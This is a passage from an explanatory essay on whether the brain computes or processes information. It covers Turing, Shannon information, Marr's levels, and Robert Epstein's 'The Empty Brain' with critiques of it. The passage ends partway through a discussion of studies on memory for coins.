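# Whether the brain is an information processor: the critique of computational metaphors for mind

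## What does it mean to say that the brain processes information?

Most scientists who study the brain describe it as an organ that processes information. The eyes, ears and skin send in signals, which neurons (nerve cells) encode as trains of brief electrical pulses called spikes. The brain stores some of what arrives, retrieves it later and uses it to control the body. Computer scientists describe computers in almost the same words because the two vocabularies developed together in the mid-twentieth century.

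A minority of psychologists, philosophers and neuroscientists think the shared vocabulary is misleading. The best-known attack is the psychologist Robert Epstein's 2016 essay "The Empty Brain", which criticizes describing the mind in computer terms such as storing, retrieving, encoding and processing. Epstein called this the information-processing metaphor. Others, such as the neuroscientist Romain Brette, go further. *Brains beyond computers* (Brette, 2026), the abstract of a talk about Brette's 2026 book *The Brain, In Theory*, describes even computation, information and prediction as poor tools for studying living brains.

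People in this debate often slide between three claims, and they need very different evidence.

The boldest claim is that the brain works like a laptop, a manufactured device that runs programs on stored data. Brette (2022), in *Brains as Computers*, grants that nobody thinks people have a hard drive and USB ports, so the claim has no defenders in its crudest form. A more serious version is that something in the brain acts as a program. According to Brette, in *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt*, this would require elements such as synaptic weights (the strengths of the connections between neurons) that can change arbitrarily in view of some goal. This raises the question of who or what changes them.

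To say that the brain processes information means, roughly, that events inside the head vary with events outside it and that the brain uses this correlation. A separate claim is that the brain computes, meaning that it transforms, according to rules, states that stand for something. Philosophers dispute what exactly counts as computation.

Someone can accept that the brain computes and still completely reject the claim that it works like a laptop. A slide rule computes, for example, but it has no program, files or processor. An engineer multiplies two numbers on it by sliding one marked stick along another and reading off the combined length. If brains compute in some such way, listing the differences between brains and laptops would not show that brains don't compute.

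### Computers with pencils

Before electronic machines arrived, "computer" was a job title, and many thousands of people in business, government and research calculated by rote for a living. A clerk doing long division follows an algorithm, a finite list of elementary steps that turns an input into an output, and doesn't need to know why it works. Jack Copeland's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the conditions for what logicians call an effective method. The method must consist of a finite number of exact instructions and, if followed without error, produce the result in a finite number of steps. A person must be able, in principle, to carry it out with only paper and pencil, and without insight or ingenuity.

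In the 1930s mathematicians wanted to know whether there are questions that no step-by-step method can answer. To prove that no method exists, they first needed an exact account of what counts as a method. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, developed this account by examining what a person does when calculating.

Alan Turing imagined a clerk calculating on squared paper, like a child's arithmetic book. He argued that the page's second dimension is unnecessary, so a long tape of squares will do. The clerk uses a finite stock of symbols, because in an infinite stock some would look too alike to tell apart. The clerk can take in only so many squares at a glance (it is hard to see at once whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number) and can shift attention only a limited distance at a time. The clerk's next step depends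 on the symbols in view and on the clerk's "state of mind", and Turing supposed that the number of relevant states of mind is finite too. In case this sounded too psychological, he showed that the state of mind could be replaced by a written note, left by the clerk after each step, of how to continue.

A Turing machine has a tape, a head that scans one square at a time, a finite set of internal states and a table of rules. Given the current state and the scanned symbol, the table determines what to write or erase, whether to move a square left or right, and which state to enter. Turing's first example prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever, with a blank square after each. It needs four states: the first prints 0 and moves right, the second moves right, the third prints 1 and moves right, and the fourth moves right and returns to the first. The Turing machine is a mathematical idea, so describing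 a laptop or a brain as a computer does not imply that it contains a tape.

Turing then described a universal machine. A rule table is a string of symbols, so it can be written on a tape. The universal machine reads the table and does whatever a machine with that table would do. Programmable computers rest on this idea that one fixed device can do different jobs depending on its instructions.

A function is computable if an algorithm can calculate its values. Addition is computable, and so is testing whether a number is prime. Turing proved that some well-defined tasks are not computable. For example, no Turing machine can determine, for every formula of standard first-order logic, whether it is provable. The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. It is also named for the logician Alonzo Church, who independently reached an equivalent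 result. Because "effective method" is an informal notion, most logicians have thought the thesis cannot be strictly proved, though some now disagree. The evidence for it is still strong, because logicians have tried to make the notion exact in many different ways, and every attempt has produced the same class of functions.

Copeland stresses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the Church-Turing thesis concerns what a person can achieve by rote with pencil and paper. It has no implications for what other machines can do, let alone for how brains work. An algorithm can also predict the behaviour of something that doesn't run an algorithm. Brette gives the example of the solar system. Astronomers calculate the positions of planets step by step, but the planets just move as the laws of motion require. The phrase "the brain's algorithm" is similarly ambiguous, since it may refer to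 steps the brain takes or only to equations that fit its behaviour.

### One number, two ways

Turing's clerk worked with digits. In *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer* (2022), the philosopher Corey Maley points out that many human computers also used slide rules, and that digits are only one way to represent a number. In his example, the number is 86. A digital machine represents a number by a string of digits, so it can hold 86 as 01010110. The places, from the left, are worth 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so the four 1s give 64 + 16 + 4 + 2. The circuit might keep each 1 at five volts and each 0 at zero. An analogue machine represents a number by a magnitude, so it can hold 86 as a single component at 86 volts.

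If one of the five-volt digits drops to 4.8 volts, the digital circuit still treats it as a 1 and the number stays the same, but if the 86-volt component drops by the same amount, it now represents 85.8. The two machines also double the number differently. A digital machine can shift every digit one place to the left, giving 10101100, while an analogue machine doubles the voltage.

On Maley's account, both machines compute because a mechanism manipulates a representation by changing the property that does the representing. Changing a circuit's voltages therefore counts as computing, but warming the circuit with a hair dryer or painting it red does not. The account also explains why the computers people have built from gears, flowing liquid, marbles and Tinkertoys are as much computers as those made of silicon. Philosophers call a process medium independent if it can run in any material with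 enough of the right kind of variation. Digestion is not medium independent, because marbles that moved in the pattern of a stomach's enzymes would not digest anything.

Piccinini and Scarantino's *Computation vs. Information Processing* uses medium independence to define generic computation, a very broad notion that covers digital and analogue machines and leaves room for brains that are neither. In their view, spikes seem to matter mainly for their rate, rather than for what they consist of. If so, brains compute in the generic sense more or less by definition. Maley thinks this computation is probably analogue, since a firing rate is a magnitude. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts had concluded in 1943 that it was digital, because a single spike either happens or doesn't, much like a digit. All of these accounts describe something very different from a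 laptop, but they all assume that the pattern of spikes matters and the living material mostly doesn't. A critic who thinks brains depend on their biology in the way stomachs do would reject that assumption.

### Information without meaning

A fair coin toss has two equally likely outcomes, and seeing the result removes one bit of uncertainty. The engineer Claude Shannon generalised this in 1948. An outcome with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, which for a fair coin is log₂ 2, or one. Rarer outcomes carry more. Piccinini and Scarantino consider an experiment with two possible results, of probability 0.9999 and 0.0001. By Shannon's formula, the near-certain result carries about 0.00014 bits and the rare one about 13.3.

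Neuroscientists mostly use a version of the measure that relates one variable to another. Suppose a friend looks at the coin and phones in the result, but gets it wrong one time in ten. The call reduces the listener's uncertainty from one bit to about 0.47 bits, so it carries about 0.53 bits of information about the coin. A call from a perfectly reliable friend would carry the whole bit, and so would a call from a friend who always lied, because a listener who knew this could reverse the report.

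Shannon information is very different from information in the ordinary sense, and Shannon was explicit that meaning was irrelevant to the engineering problem. Piccinini and Scarantino compare the word "avocado" with a nonsense string of similar length. If the nonsense string is less expected, it carries more Shannon information. Likewise, a fair coin toss yields one bit whether it decides who washes up or who inherits the house. A physiologist who reports that a neuron carries two bits about a flash of light is describing how reliably spikes and flashes go together. The report can be correct and useful without settling whether the spikes mean anything to the animal.

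Computation is also distinct from information processing. When someone multiplies two arbitrary numbers on a calculator, the calculator performs a computation even though the digits need not correlate with anything in the world. Once the inputs are in place the answer is certain, so its digits carry no new information in Shannon's sense. Conversely, a device that converts a digital recording into a smooth voltage processes information without doing any digital computation. Piccinini and Scarantino still count this as generic computation, because their broad definition covers any processing of Shannon information. So whether "the brain processes information" implies "the brain computes" depends on how broadly the speaker defines "computes".

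### When a state can be wrong

Shannon left out what signals stand for. In 1957 the philosopher Paul Grice distinguished two kinds of meaning, and Piccinini and Scarantino apply his distinction to information. Spots mean measles, and three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full. If the patient turns out not to have measles, then the spots didn't mean measles after all. But if a conductor rings three times on a half-empty bus, the rings are false but still mean "full".

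In the sense that matters for the brain, a representation is an inner state that stands for something else, guides behaviour accordingly and can be wrong. Maley's example is the noctuid moth, which bats hunt by echolocation. The louder the bat's cries, the faster the neurons in the moth's ear fire. The moth steers away from the sound when the firing rate is low, and dives erratically or folds its wings when it is high. Maley concludes that the firing rate represents how close the bat is, and that the circuits that use this rate to select a manoeuvre are computing.

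The moth example is useful partly because it is open to dispute. Suppose an experimenter plays loud bat cries through a loudspeaker and the moth dives. We could say that the moth wrongly represents a bat as present, or that its ear responds correctly to loud ultrasound and the human observer supplies the ideas of "bat" and "mistake". Much of the dispute over information in the brain is about whether anything about the animal itself favours one description over the other.

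Philosophers also disagree about whether computing requires representations. Maley thinks it does, as did Jerry Fodor, one of the main developers of the computational theory of mind. Gualtiero Piccinini thinks it doesn't, since a machine can apply rules to a nonsense string as easily as to a word. On his view, neurons could compute even if they represented nothing.

### Marr's three levels

In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr proposed that a full explanation of an information-processing system covers what the system computes and why, what procedure it uses, and what physical material carries out that procedure. He called these the computational, algorithmic (or representational) and implementational levels.

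Adding up a shopping bill can be described at three levels. At the computational level, the task is to find the total owed, which explains why the order of the items makes no difference and why a purchase and its refund cancel out. The algorithmic level describes the procedure. A shopper may add column by column and carry the tens, or keep a running total in their head, while the till works in binary. The implementational level concerns the pencil and paper, the transistors or the shopper's neurons. Most people understand a till at the computational level but not at the other two.

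Brain science has the same structure, and claims at different levels need separate evidence. The claim that a circuit works out where a sound comes from may be true even if the proposed procedure, such as comparing the sound's arrival times at the two ears, is wrong. But the levels may not always be so separate. Maley suspects that analogue computing does not allow a sharp line between the algorithmic and implementational levels. In a slide rule, for example, the length of the stick both represents the number and is a physical property of the stick.

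### Metaphor, analogy or theory

The standard view, that the brain receives information, computes over it and sends out commands, took shape within about twenty years. McCulloch and Pitts applied Turing's notion of computation to networks of neurons in 1943. Shannon's theory of communication and the mathematician Norbert Wiener's work on control in animals and machines both appeared in 1948. Psychologists such as George Miller took up Shannon's measure of information almost immediately, and by the end of the 1950s the ideas about computation and information had merged into this view.

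John Searle, an opponent of the computational view, gives one of the clearest statements of its appeal in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, a 1990 address to fellow philosophers. He starts from the fact that some thinking is plainly algorithmic. A person and a machine can do long division by following the same steps, the person consciously and the machine not. Perhaps much of what the brain does without our noticing, such as recognising a face or understanding a sentence, also consists of steps. If so, scientists could look for those steps by writing programs that match human performance and then checking whether people get there the same way. This is a reasonable research programme, and it does not require the brain to resemble a laptop. It also differs from the claim that a computer could simulate a brain, which Searle accepts but thinks trivial, since computers can simulate the weather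 too.

But people now use the words of that programme far beyond the cases where anyone has identified steps, and it is then often unclear what kind of claim they are making. Brette distinguishes analogies, which are explicit comparisons, from metaphors, which are implicit ones. "Memory is like a filing system in these respects" is an analogy, while "the brain retrieves the file" is a metaphor, which the speaker may not notice.

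Researchers can check an analogy point by point. *The brain-computer analogy* (Matassi and Martinez, 2023) draws on the philosopher Mary Hesse's division of points of comparison into positive (known to be shared), negative (known to differ) and neutral (not yet known). Brains and laptops are alike in that past inputs affect their present responses, but they differ in that nobody manufactured the brain. Whether the brain keeps a particular memory in a particular place, as a laptop keeps a file, would have started out as a neutral point. The neutral points are the useful ones because they give researchers something to investigate.

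A literal theory is more open to refutation than a metaphor. Maley claims that the brain literally computes, and says this would be false if the brain used no representations or if its mechanisms didn't operate on the properties that do the representing. Brette thinks most neuroscientists talk of algorithms, codes and hardware more loosely, rarely comparing the brain with a computer outright or saying what in the brain the words refer to. The word "memory" described people before it described machines, so explaining human memory by pointing to computer memory can seem more illuminating than it is.

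A word's history is weak evidence of whether people now use it literally, though. Physicists took "force" and "work" from everyday language, defined them exactly, and now use them literally. "Bit" and "computable" have similarly exact definitions, but people often say that a brain "stores" or "encodes" something without defining those verbs as precisely.

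## What did Robert Epstein argue in "The Empty Brain"?

Robert Epstein trained at Harvard in the laboratory of the behaviourist B. F. Skinner. Behaviourists tried to explain animal and human behaviour through surroundings and past rewards and punishments, without appealing to inner mental states. Epstein later became editor-in-chief of *Psychology Today* and then a senior researcher at the American Institute for Behavioral Research and Technology in California. The online magazine Aeon published "The Empty Brain" on 18 May 2016, according to the institute. In 2024 the essay was still first among the popular pieces on Aeon's *Psychology* page.

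In *The Empty Brain*, Epstein argues that people do not store words, pictures or rules, do not retrieve them, and do not process information. He thinks psychologists believe otherwise because computers happened to be the most impressive machines of their time. As evidence, he offers a student's drawing of a dollar bill, some remarks on memory and an account of how a fielder catches a ball. He also makes a general argument that would matter even if all of those examples failed.

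### Babies and laptops

Epstein begins with what newborn babies can do. Their vision is blurry, but they pay special attention to faces and soon pick out their mother's. They have more than a dozen reflexes, such as turning towards whatever brushes a cheek, holding their breath under water, and gripping hard enough to nearly support their own weight. They also have powerful ways of learning. Epstein then lists what he says they lack, including information, data, rules, knowledge, representations, algorithms, memories, processors and buffers, and argues that people never develop these things either.

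Epstein's list mixes computer parts with much more general notions. A buffer is a component that holds data briefly on its way elsewhere, and a baby may have none. But if a touch is equally likely on either cheek, a baby that always turns to the correct side uses one bit of Shannon information, because the turn depends on where the touch was. Epstein's own example is therefore information processing, at least in the weak sense of using a correlation. It is not evidence that babies are born with rules or representations, but Epstein denies that they are born with information as well.

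Jeffrey Shallit, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, replied the day after the essay appeared. In *Yes, Your Brain Certainly Is a Computer*, Shallit (2016) objected that all living things are born with information, since DNA is a code with four chemical letters. That is true, but a baby's reflexes are a better example, because DNA could specify its proteins without putting any rules in its brain.

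Epstein explains that a computer stores the word "dog" as three groups of eight ones and zeros, one group for each letter, and a photograph of his cat as a pattern of about a million such groups. It moves these patterns between physical storage areas, copies them, and alters them by following rules that it also stores. He says that computers really do store, retrieve and process information, with algorithms guiding everything they do, and that humans "do not – never did, never will."

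This is a fair account of a laptop, but it leaves out slide rules and other analogue computers. Gary Marcus, then a psychologist at New York University, pointed out in his New York Times op-ed *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer* (2015) that most early computers were analogue. The op-ed appeared a year before Epstein's essay and already answered a good part of it. Marcus says that the brain is not a Macintosh or a PC, but he argues that there are many ways to build a computer and that scientists should find out which kind the brain is.

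Marcus also responds to the usual claims about how brains differ from computers. He points out that desktop computers have always done some things simultaneously, and graphics chips do far more, against the claim that only brains do many things at once. He also rejects the claim that brains are analogue and computers digital, since computers can be either and nobody yet knows which description fits the brain. He is less convincing on emotion. He says that brain regions that modulate emotions, such as the amygdala, do pretty much what computers do because they transmit signals and turn inputs into outputs, but by that standard a stomach computes too.

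Shallit parodied the argument that brains cannot compute because they lack registers and bytes. In his parody, one speaker announces that the Americans have invented a flying machine. The other asks what kind of feathers it has and, on hearing that it has none, declares that it cannot fly. The parody refutes the argument, but it gives no positive reason to think that brains do compute. Anyone can see that an aeroplane stays up, but whether brains compute is in dispute.

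In *What is a "computer"?*, the biologist P. Z. Myers, who has a degree in neuroscience, accuses Epstein of assuming that an inner representation would have to be something like a photograph. Myers had just changed some dollars in Seoul. He recognised the Korean notes as money at once from the feel of the paper, the digits, the fine printing and the portrait, although the colours, denominations and face were new to him. At home he could pick out the right notes and coins almost without thinking, but in Korea he had to study each note and count the zeros. Something specific to American money must have stayed with him from past experience. However, Myers describes it as a hierarchy of associations, which a pupil of Skinner like Epstein could readily accept. The two men may disagree more about whether to call this a representation than about what is in the head.

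### The run of past metaphors

Epstein takes his history of metaphors for the mind from *In Our Own Image* (2015), by the artificial intelligence expert George Zarkadakis. In the Bible, God made people from clay and gave them a spirit. After the rise of hydraulic engineering in the third century BCE, people explained body and mind by the flow of fluids called humours, an idea that lasted more than 1,600 years. Clockwork automata encouraged René Descartes to describe humans as complex machines. Thomas Hobbes traced thinking to small mechanical motions in the brain, and in the mid-1800s the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz compared the brain to a telegraph. Epstein expects the computer metaphor to be replaced too, either by another metaphor or by actual knowledge.

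The history is more complicated than this. Hippocratic physicians were writing about the humours around 400 BCE, before the engineering that supposedly inspired the idea. Marcus, who concedes that science has a poor record of comparing brains with the latest technology, associates Descartes with hydraulic pumps rather than clockwork. Still, thinkers have often compared the mind to the most impressive technology of their day, which is a reason to be suspicious when people do it again.

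Epstein's list of failed metaphors is little more than grounds for suspicion, because each one failed for its own reasons. The hydraulic theory of nerves failed because nerves do not work by pumping fluid. Rejecting the computational view would take a similar finding against it. Epstein also lists only the failures. The comparison of the heart to a pump succeeded so well that Marcus can say the heart is literally a biological pump.

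Some of the comparisons on Epstein's list were also partly right. Nerves do carry electrical signals, and Helmholtz, who had measured the signals' speed, saw a real likeness between nerves and telegraph wires. The wires all carry the same kind of current, and the current's effect depends on the apparatus at the far end. Similarly, pulses in the nerves from the eye and the ear are much alike.

Unlike clay and clockwork, computation also has a mathematical theory that does not depend on any particular machine. Turing began from a human clerk, so the comparison originally ran from the person to the machine. *The brain and the computer*, an article hostile to the comparison, calls it the "most grossly misleading metaphor of all". Yet it also credits the comparison with producing a model of the single neuron and a mathematical theory of the whole brain, which it describes as unique among such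 analogies. An exact theory can still be false of the brain, as the theory of gears is.

### What von Neumann said

Epstein's main example from the computer age is *The Computer and the Brain* (1958), by the mathematician John von Neumann, who helped to design some of the first electronic computers. Von Neumann wrote it as a set of lectures for Yale and died in February 1957, before finishing the manuscript. Epstein says von Neumann "stated flatly" that the nervous system is "prima facie digital".

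Von Neumann explained why he chose the phrase "prima facie", which means "at first sight". Like McCulloch and Pitts, he treated a pulse as 1 and its absence as 0. A neuron that fires only when two others fire together behaves like a logical "and", and one that fires when either does behaves like an "or". *Von Neumann on the brain* (2015) quotes his main statements of the digital view and notes that he held it despite the neuron's evident analogue chemistry. But von Neumann called this picture an idealisation. He wrote that once the details are restored, the digital character "no longer stands out quite so clearly and unequivocally".

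He gave many of those details. Hundreds of connections may converge on one neuron, and their positions may matter as well as their number. Some fibres in the optic nerve respond to changes in light rather than its level. Many processes switch back and forth between digital and analogue. For instance, pulses make a muscle contract, which is a continuous change, and receptors then sense the contraction and send new pulses.

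Neurons signal the strength of a stimulus by how often they fire, usually between 50 and 200 times a second. Von Neumann estimated that this gives a precision of two or three decimal places, while he expected a computer doing a comparably complicated task to need ten or twelve. Later steps in a long calculation amplify earlier errors, so a system this imprecise cannot rely on long chains of arithmetic. It is robust, though, because losing a pulse barely changes a frequency, while losing a digit can make a number meaningless. Von Neumann called this way of signalling "not digital but statistical", and he concluded that the brain's logic and mathematics must differ in structure from those people write down. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland also stressed the analogue side of the brain in introducing the book's second edition.

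Von Neumann's pages on memory would have supported Epstein's argument better, because there the computer did shape what a scientist expected to find in the brain. Von Neumann admitted that nobody knew where or how the brain kept its memories, and he compared his contemporaries to the Greeks who placed the mind in the diaphragm. He was still sure that the brain must have a memory, partly because every artificial computer had needed one. He estimated its size at 2.8 × 10²⁰ bits, assuming that ten billion neurons each take in 14 bits a second for 60 years and that nothing is ever truly erased.

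### The syllogism

Epstein thinks the information-processing view of the brain rests on one piece of bad reasoning. The reasoning starts from the premises that all computers can behave intelligently and that all computers are information processors, and concludes that everything that can behave intelligently is an information processor. He is right that the conclusion doesn't follow. All dogs are animals and all dogs bark, but not all animals bark.

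Epstein names nobody who argues this way, however. Von Neumann's remarks about memory come closest, but they are an educated guess about one component, and he admitted his ignorance when he made it. Shallit objects that nobody believes the opening premise, because many computers are too simple to be intelligent. His example is a two-state machine that computes the Thue-Morse sequence, a well-known string of 0s and 1s. The machine only reads a number in binary and tracks whether it has read an odd or even number of 1s.

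Shallit then offers what he calls the real syllogism. People process information, since they can add and multiply. They also store it, since Shallit can remember his social security number. Things that do both are called computers, so people are computers. The reasoning is valid, but it will persuade only people who already agree. Epstein accepts that people can recite what they have learned but denies that this involves storage. The definition is also so broad that it covers a pocket calculator with a memory key, so we learn little from the conclusion about what kind of computer a brain might be.

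Cognitive scientists have a better argument, which starts not from computers but from behaviour that depends on something the animal is not currently sensing. Suppose that what an animal does today varies reliably with where it found food yesterday. It is no longer sensing yesterday's food, so something inside it must now differ according to where the food was. That is enough for its inner state to carry information in Shannon's sense. Suppose also that the same state leads to different movements depending on where the animal starts and what it wants. Then the state is not a fixed link between a stimulus and a movement. A natural explanation is that it stands for the location of the food, and that other processes in the animal use it.

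The last step is an inference to the best explanation, so a better explanation could overturn it. Shallit illustrates the earlier steps with a simple example. Nobody is born able to say "Epstein", but people who have read enough of Epstein's essays can say it. Something must have changed to make this possible, and the change was in the brain, not in the arm or the foot.

### Rats that learned without reward

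In place of the computer metaphor, Epstein describes how three kinds of experience change people. They observe what happens around them, they encounter unimportant things paired with important ones, such as sirens with police cars, and they are rewarded or punished for what they do. He says the brain is then "changed in an orderly way" that allows a person to sing a song or recite a poem, without having stored anything.

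Edward Tolman, a Berkeley psychologist who was himself a behaviourist, ran experiments long before the computer age that make this look incomplete. Macmillan's *Latent Learning* describes the study that Tolman published with Charles Honzik in 1930, which followed three groups of rats in a maze. One group found food at the end from the first day, and its errors fell steadily. A second group never found food and kept making many errors. The third found food every day from day 11 but none before, and on day 12 its errors dropped sharply. Tolman concluded that these rats had been learning the maze all along and showed it only when they had a reason to. He called this latent learning.

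Reward cannot easily explain the result. The food on day 11 came at the end of a run that still contained many wrong turns, so it should have strengthened those turns along with the right ones. Pairing could connect the end of the maze with food, but that doesn't explain how a rat finds its way there from the start. A behaviourist might answer that dead ends are mildly unpleasant, so the unfed rats were learning in the ordinary way. But then their errors should have fallen steadily before day 11, much as the fed rats' errors did.

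This leaves observation, which is on Epstein's list, and a wandering rat certainly observes the maze. Epstein could say that observing the maze changed the rats in an orderly way, but that explanation depends entirely on what "orderly" means. The change had to preserve which turns lead where, have little visible effect for days, and then guide the rats once there was food to reach. Explaining that order means describing something very like stored information about the maze.

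In 1946 Tolman, Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish tested whether rats learn more than a sequence of turns. They trained rats to reach food by a roundabout path, then blocked that path and opened 18 others that fanned out from the starting area. The rats most often chose a path that pointed close to where the food had been. They had never been down it, so habit alone would not produce that choice. The experiment is weaker evidence than the study of latent learning, because a lamp near the food may have served as a beacon and later attempts to repeat the result had mixed success.

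*From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, a personal history of the field, describes how Clark Hull, one of Tolman's opponents, hoped to calculate the exact probability of each response on each trial from quantities such as drive and habit strength. In this stimulus-response theory, learning strengthens connections between stimuli and responses. According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, a favourite comparison was the telephone switchboard, which connects incoming calls from the senses to outgoing lines to the muscles. Tolman proposed replacing the switchboard with a map room, where the rat's brain turns incoming signals into a "cognitive map" of its surroundings.

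Many textbooks treat that phrase as the start of modern cognitive psychology, but historians now dispute this. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that Tolman used the map as a metaphor for the causes of behaviour that psychologists could chart, and never meant a map inside the rat. Tolman described his models as merely "an aid to thinking", and he hardly mentioned the maps again in the remaining 12 years of his career. *Ambivalent Tolman* (2026) also argues that it is an anachronism to read the early Tolman as a cognitive psychologist, but grants that his wording invited this reading. If they are right, people should stop citing Tolman as a convert, though the inference from his rats' behaviour doesn't depend on what he thought a map was.

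### The challenge, and the transducer

About a year before the essay appeared, Epstein visited what he calls one of the world's most prestigious research institutes. He challenged the scientists there to explain intelligent behaviour without using any part of the information-processing metaphor. They could not, and months later they still had no answer by email. Epstein concludes that the metaphor is "sticky", meaning its language is so powerful that people struggle to think around it.

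There is some truth in this, but the scientists' failure could also mean that information processing is part of the correct explanation. Chemists would do equally badly if asked to explain burning without mentioning atoms, because atoms are part of the explanation. The result also depends heavily on which words the challenge excludes. If it excludes every word on Epstein's list, it excludes "memory", "knowledge" and "rule", which are all older than computers. Researchers have also looked for alternatives. Epstein himself cites the cognitive scientist Anthony Chemero, who explains intelligent behaviour as a direct interaction between organisms and their world. Six years after the essay, eleven researchers from psychology, neuroscience and philosophy were still looking for an alternative (Kelty-Stephen, Cisek and colleagues, 2022, *In search for an alternative to the computer metaphor of the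 mind*).

Marcus had made the opposite complaint, that too many scientists had given up on the computer analogy and put far too little in its place. With Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean, he suggested starting from the field programmable gate array, a chip whose many small blocks engineers can set up for different jobs, such as arithmetic or looking things up in a table. They thought the brain, though not literally such a chip, might also combine a limited set of basic operations, such as producing sequences or routing signals from one region to another. Marcus said the proposal's real value would lie in guiding research productively.

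Epstein says that the metaphor has produced "few, if any, insights" in half a century. Shallit's counterexample is that people find a single red R among green Rs almost instantly, whether there are ten letters or a thousand, but are much slower to find a green R among green Ls, red Rs and red Ls. Shallit explains the difference by distinguishing parallel from sequential algorithms. The visual system can check the whole scene at once for one feature, such as redness, but has to work through the letters to find a particular combination of colour and shape. Whether or not the details are right, experimenters can test this hypothesis by adding letters and timing the search. As an example of the metaphor's cost, Epstein cites the Human Brain Project, which the European Union launched in 2013 with $1.3 billion. Its leader, Henry Markram, had promised to simulate a whole human brain by 2023, and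 had to step down within two years. The episode is good evidence against extravagant promises, but most computational theories of the mind do not require anyone to simulate a whole brain, so it is poor evidence against them.

Epstein also describes what he calls the uniqueness problem. He says that because the brain keeps no copy of an event, there is no reason to think a concert changes two listeners in the same way. This would make the neuroscientist's task enormously difficult and rule out uploading a mind to a computer. But differences between brains do not show that nothing is stored, since two computers can keep the same song in different formats and in different places on their disks. Shallit adds that people who grow up together learn approximately the same language, so their brains must change in ways that have at least similar effects.

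Epstein has since offered an alternative. AIBRT lists an article he published in *Discover* in August 2021, "Your brain is not a computer. It is a transducer." A transducer turns one kind of signal into another, as a microphone turns sound into an electrical current. The institute calls the idea Neural Transduction Theory and says that it is testable and does not rely on metaphor. But a transducer is a manufactured device, like a computer, so the theory either compares the brain to a machine again or claims that the brain literally is a transducer. The literal claim is true of the sense organs, since the eye turns light into nerve signals. It is also compatible with information processing, because a signal can carry information through the conversion, as happens in a telephone call.

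## What does the dollar-bill drawing show?

Epstein's main evidence is a classroom exercise he has run for many years. He asks a student to draw a dollar bill on the blackboard, "as detailed as possible". When the student has finished, he covers the drawing with a sheet of paper, tapes a real bill to the board and asks for another drawing. Then he uncovers the first drawing, which was done from memory, and the class comments on the differences.

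Jinny Hyun, an intern at Epstein's institute, made the two drawings for the essay. Epstein calls the one she drew from memory "horrible" compared with the one she copied from a bill, although she had seen dollar bills thousands of times. She was surprised, but he says her result is typical. He reasons that if her brain had stored a representation of the bill, she should have been able to retrieve it and draw from it. Because she couldn't, he concludes that no such representation exists and that neuroscientists could search for a thousand years without finding one.

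Epstein says that Hyun's brain "was changed" by seeing dollar bills in a way that let her visualise one, or re-experience seeing one, at least to some extent. If she had never seen a dollar bill, he says, her drawing from memory would probably not have resembled the copy at all.

Shallit uses almost the same observation to argue the opposite in *Yes, Your Brain Certainly Is a Computer*. He can draw a passable American dollar bill, but he couldn't draw a crystal of the mineral fletcherite, which he has never seen even in a picture. He asks how this could be so if he had no stored information about either. He and Epstein agree that seeing a thing makes a lasting change in the brain that lets a person draw it, but they disagree about whether that change is a stored representation.

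### One student at a blackboard

Epstein meant the exercise as a demonstration, not an experiment. He doesn't report how many students have done it, give scores, or define what counts as a detail. The class knows which drawing was made from memory and which was copied. The student always draws from memory first, and so has had some practice before making the copy.

The copy serves as a rough control for drawing skill, since a student who copies a bill well can evidently draw, but it doesn't control for much else. A student may leave out a detail because she never took it in, has forgotten it, can't recall it at the blackboard, or didn't think it worth drawing. The exercise doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. She might recognise the detail at once if someone showed it to her.

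The basic finding is sound, though, and more careful studies have repeated it with coins. But a bad drawing doesn't show that the brain has no representation of the bill. As Myers complains on Freethought Blogs, Epstein expects a stored representation to be a photograph. *The brain is not a computer and the world is not information*, on Joho the Blog, suggests that a believer in the computer view would probably just conclude that the brain isn't a very good computer. Even that concedes too much to Epstein, because good computers discard detail all the time.

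### A computer that would fail the test

Most photographs on phones and websites are stored with lossy compression, which discards some of the original image to make the file much smaller. The computer therefore can't rebuild the original exactly.

A tiny example shows how this works. Suppose a computer scans a strip of a dollar bill and measures the brightness of twelve neighbouring points, from 0 for black to 100 for white. Four of the points lie on a dark border, four cross some finely engraved lines, and four lie on plain grey paper:

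10, 12, 11, 13 | 90, 10, 90, 10 | 50, 52, 48, 50

To save space, the computer averages each group of four and keeps only the averages, which are 11.5, 50 and 50. If someone later asks it for a picture of the strip, the best it can do is repeat each average four times:

11.5, 11.5, 11.5, 11.5 | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50, 50

In the machine's stored version, the border is still dark and in the right place, but the engraved lines can no longer be distinguished from the plain paper. With the bill back under the scanner, the same machine can print all twelve values correctly. Its picture from memory is much worse than its copy, as Hyun's was. By Epstein's reasoning, the machine therefore stored nothing, yet Epstein himself insists that computers really do store things.

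A program could discard far more than this, keeping only a short description, such as a green rectangle with a portrait in the middle and a 1 in each corner, and produce something like a child's drawing from it. The description would still be a stored representation of a dollar bill.

A bad drawing is good evidence against an exact inner picture that the student can call up and trace. It isn't evidence against a partial, compressed or schematic record, but it doesn't show that people have one either. To find that out, we need to look at what they get right and what kinds of mistakes they make.

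### Pennies and dimes

The classic study of memory for money dates from 1979, decades before Epstein's essay. The psychologists Raymond Nickerson and Marilyn Adams tested Americans' memory of the US penny in several ways, including asking them to draw it unaided, work from lists of possible features, and choose the correct version from a set of similar drawings. Twenty people who drew the penny included and correctly placed only 39% of its features.

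The choosing test matters because it requires no drawing. Macmillan's *An Example of Encoding Failure*, a figure from a psychology textbook, reproduces the set of pennies and reports that most Americans can't pick out the real one. It attributes this to encoding failure rather than forgetting, because most people never bothered to take in the details.

Marmie, Rully and Healy (1993), psychologists at the University of Colorado, tested this kind of explanation in *On the Long-Term Retention of Studied and Understudied U.S. Coins*. They compared students' drawings of a penny with their drawings of a 1941 dime, which was no longer in production and which most students would never have seen. The dime has the same kinds of features as a penny, including a figure on each side, a date, the word "Liberty" and other inscriptions. Thirty-two students had one minute to study the dime and two minutes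 to draw each coin. The researchers told them not to worry about drawing well, but to include every element and put it in the right place.

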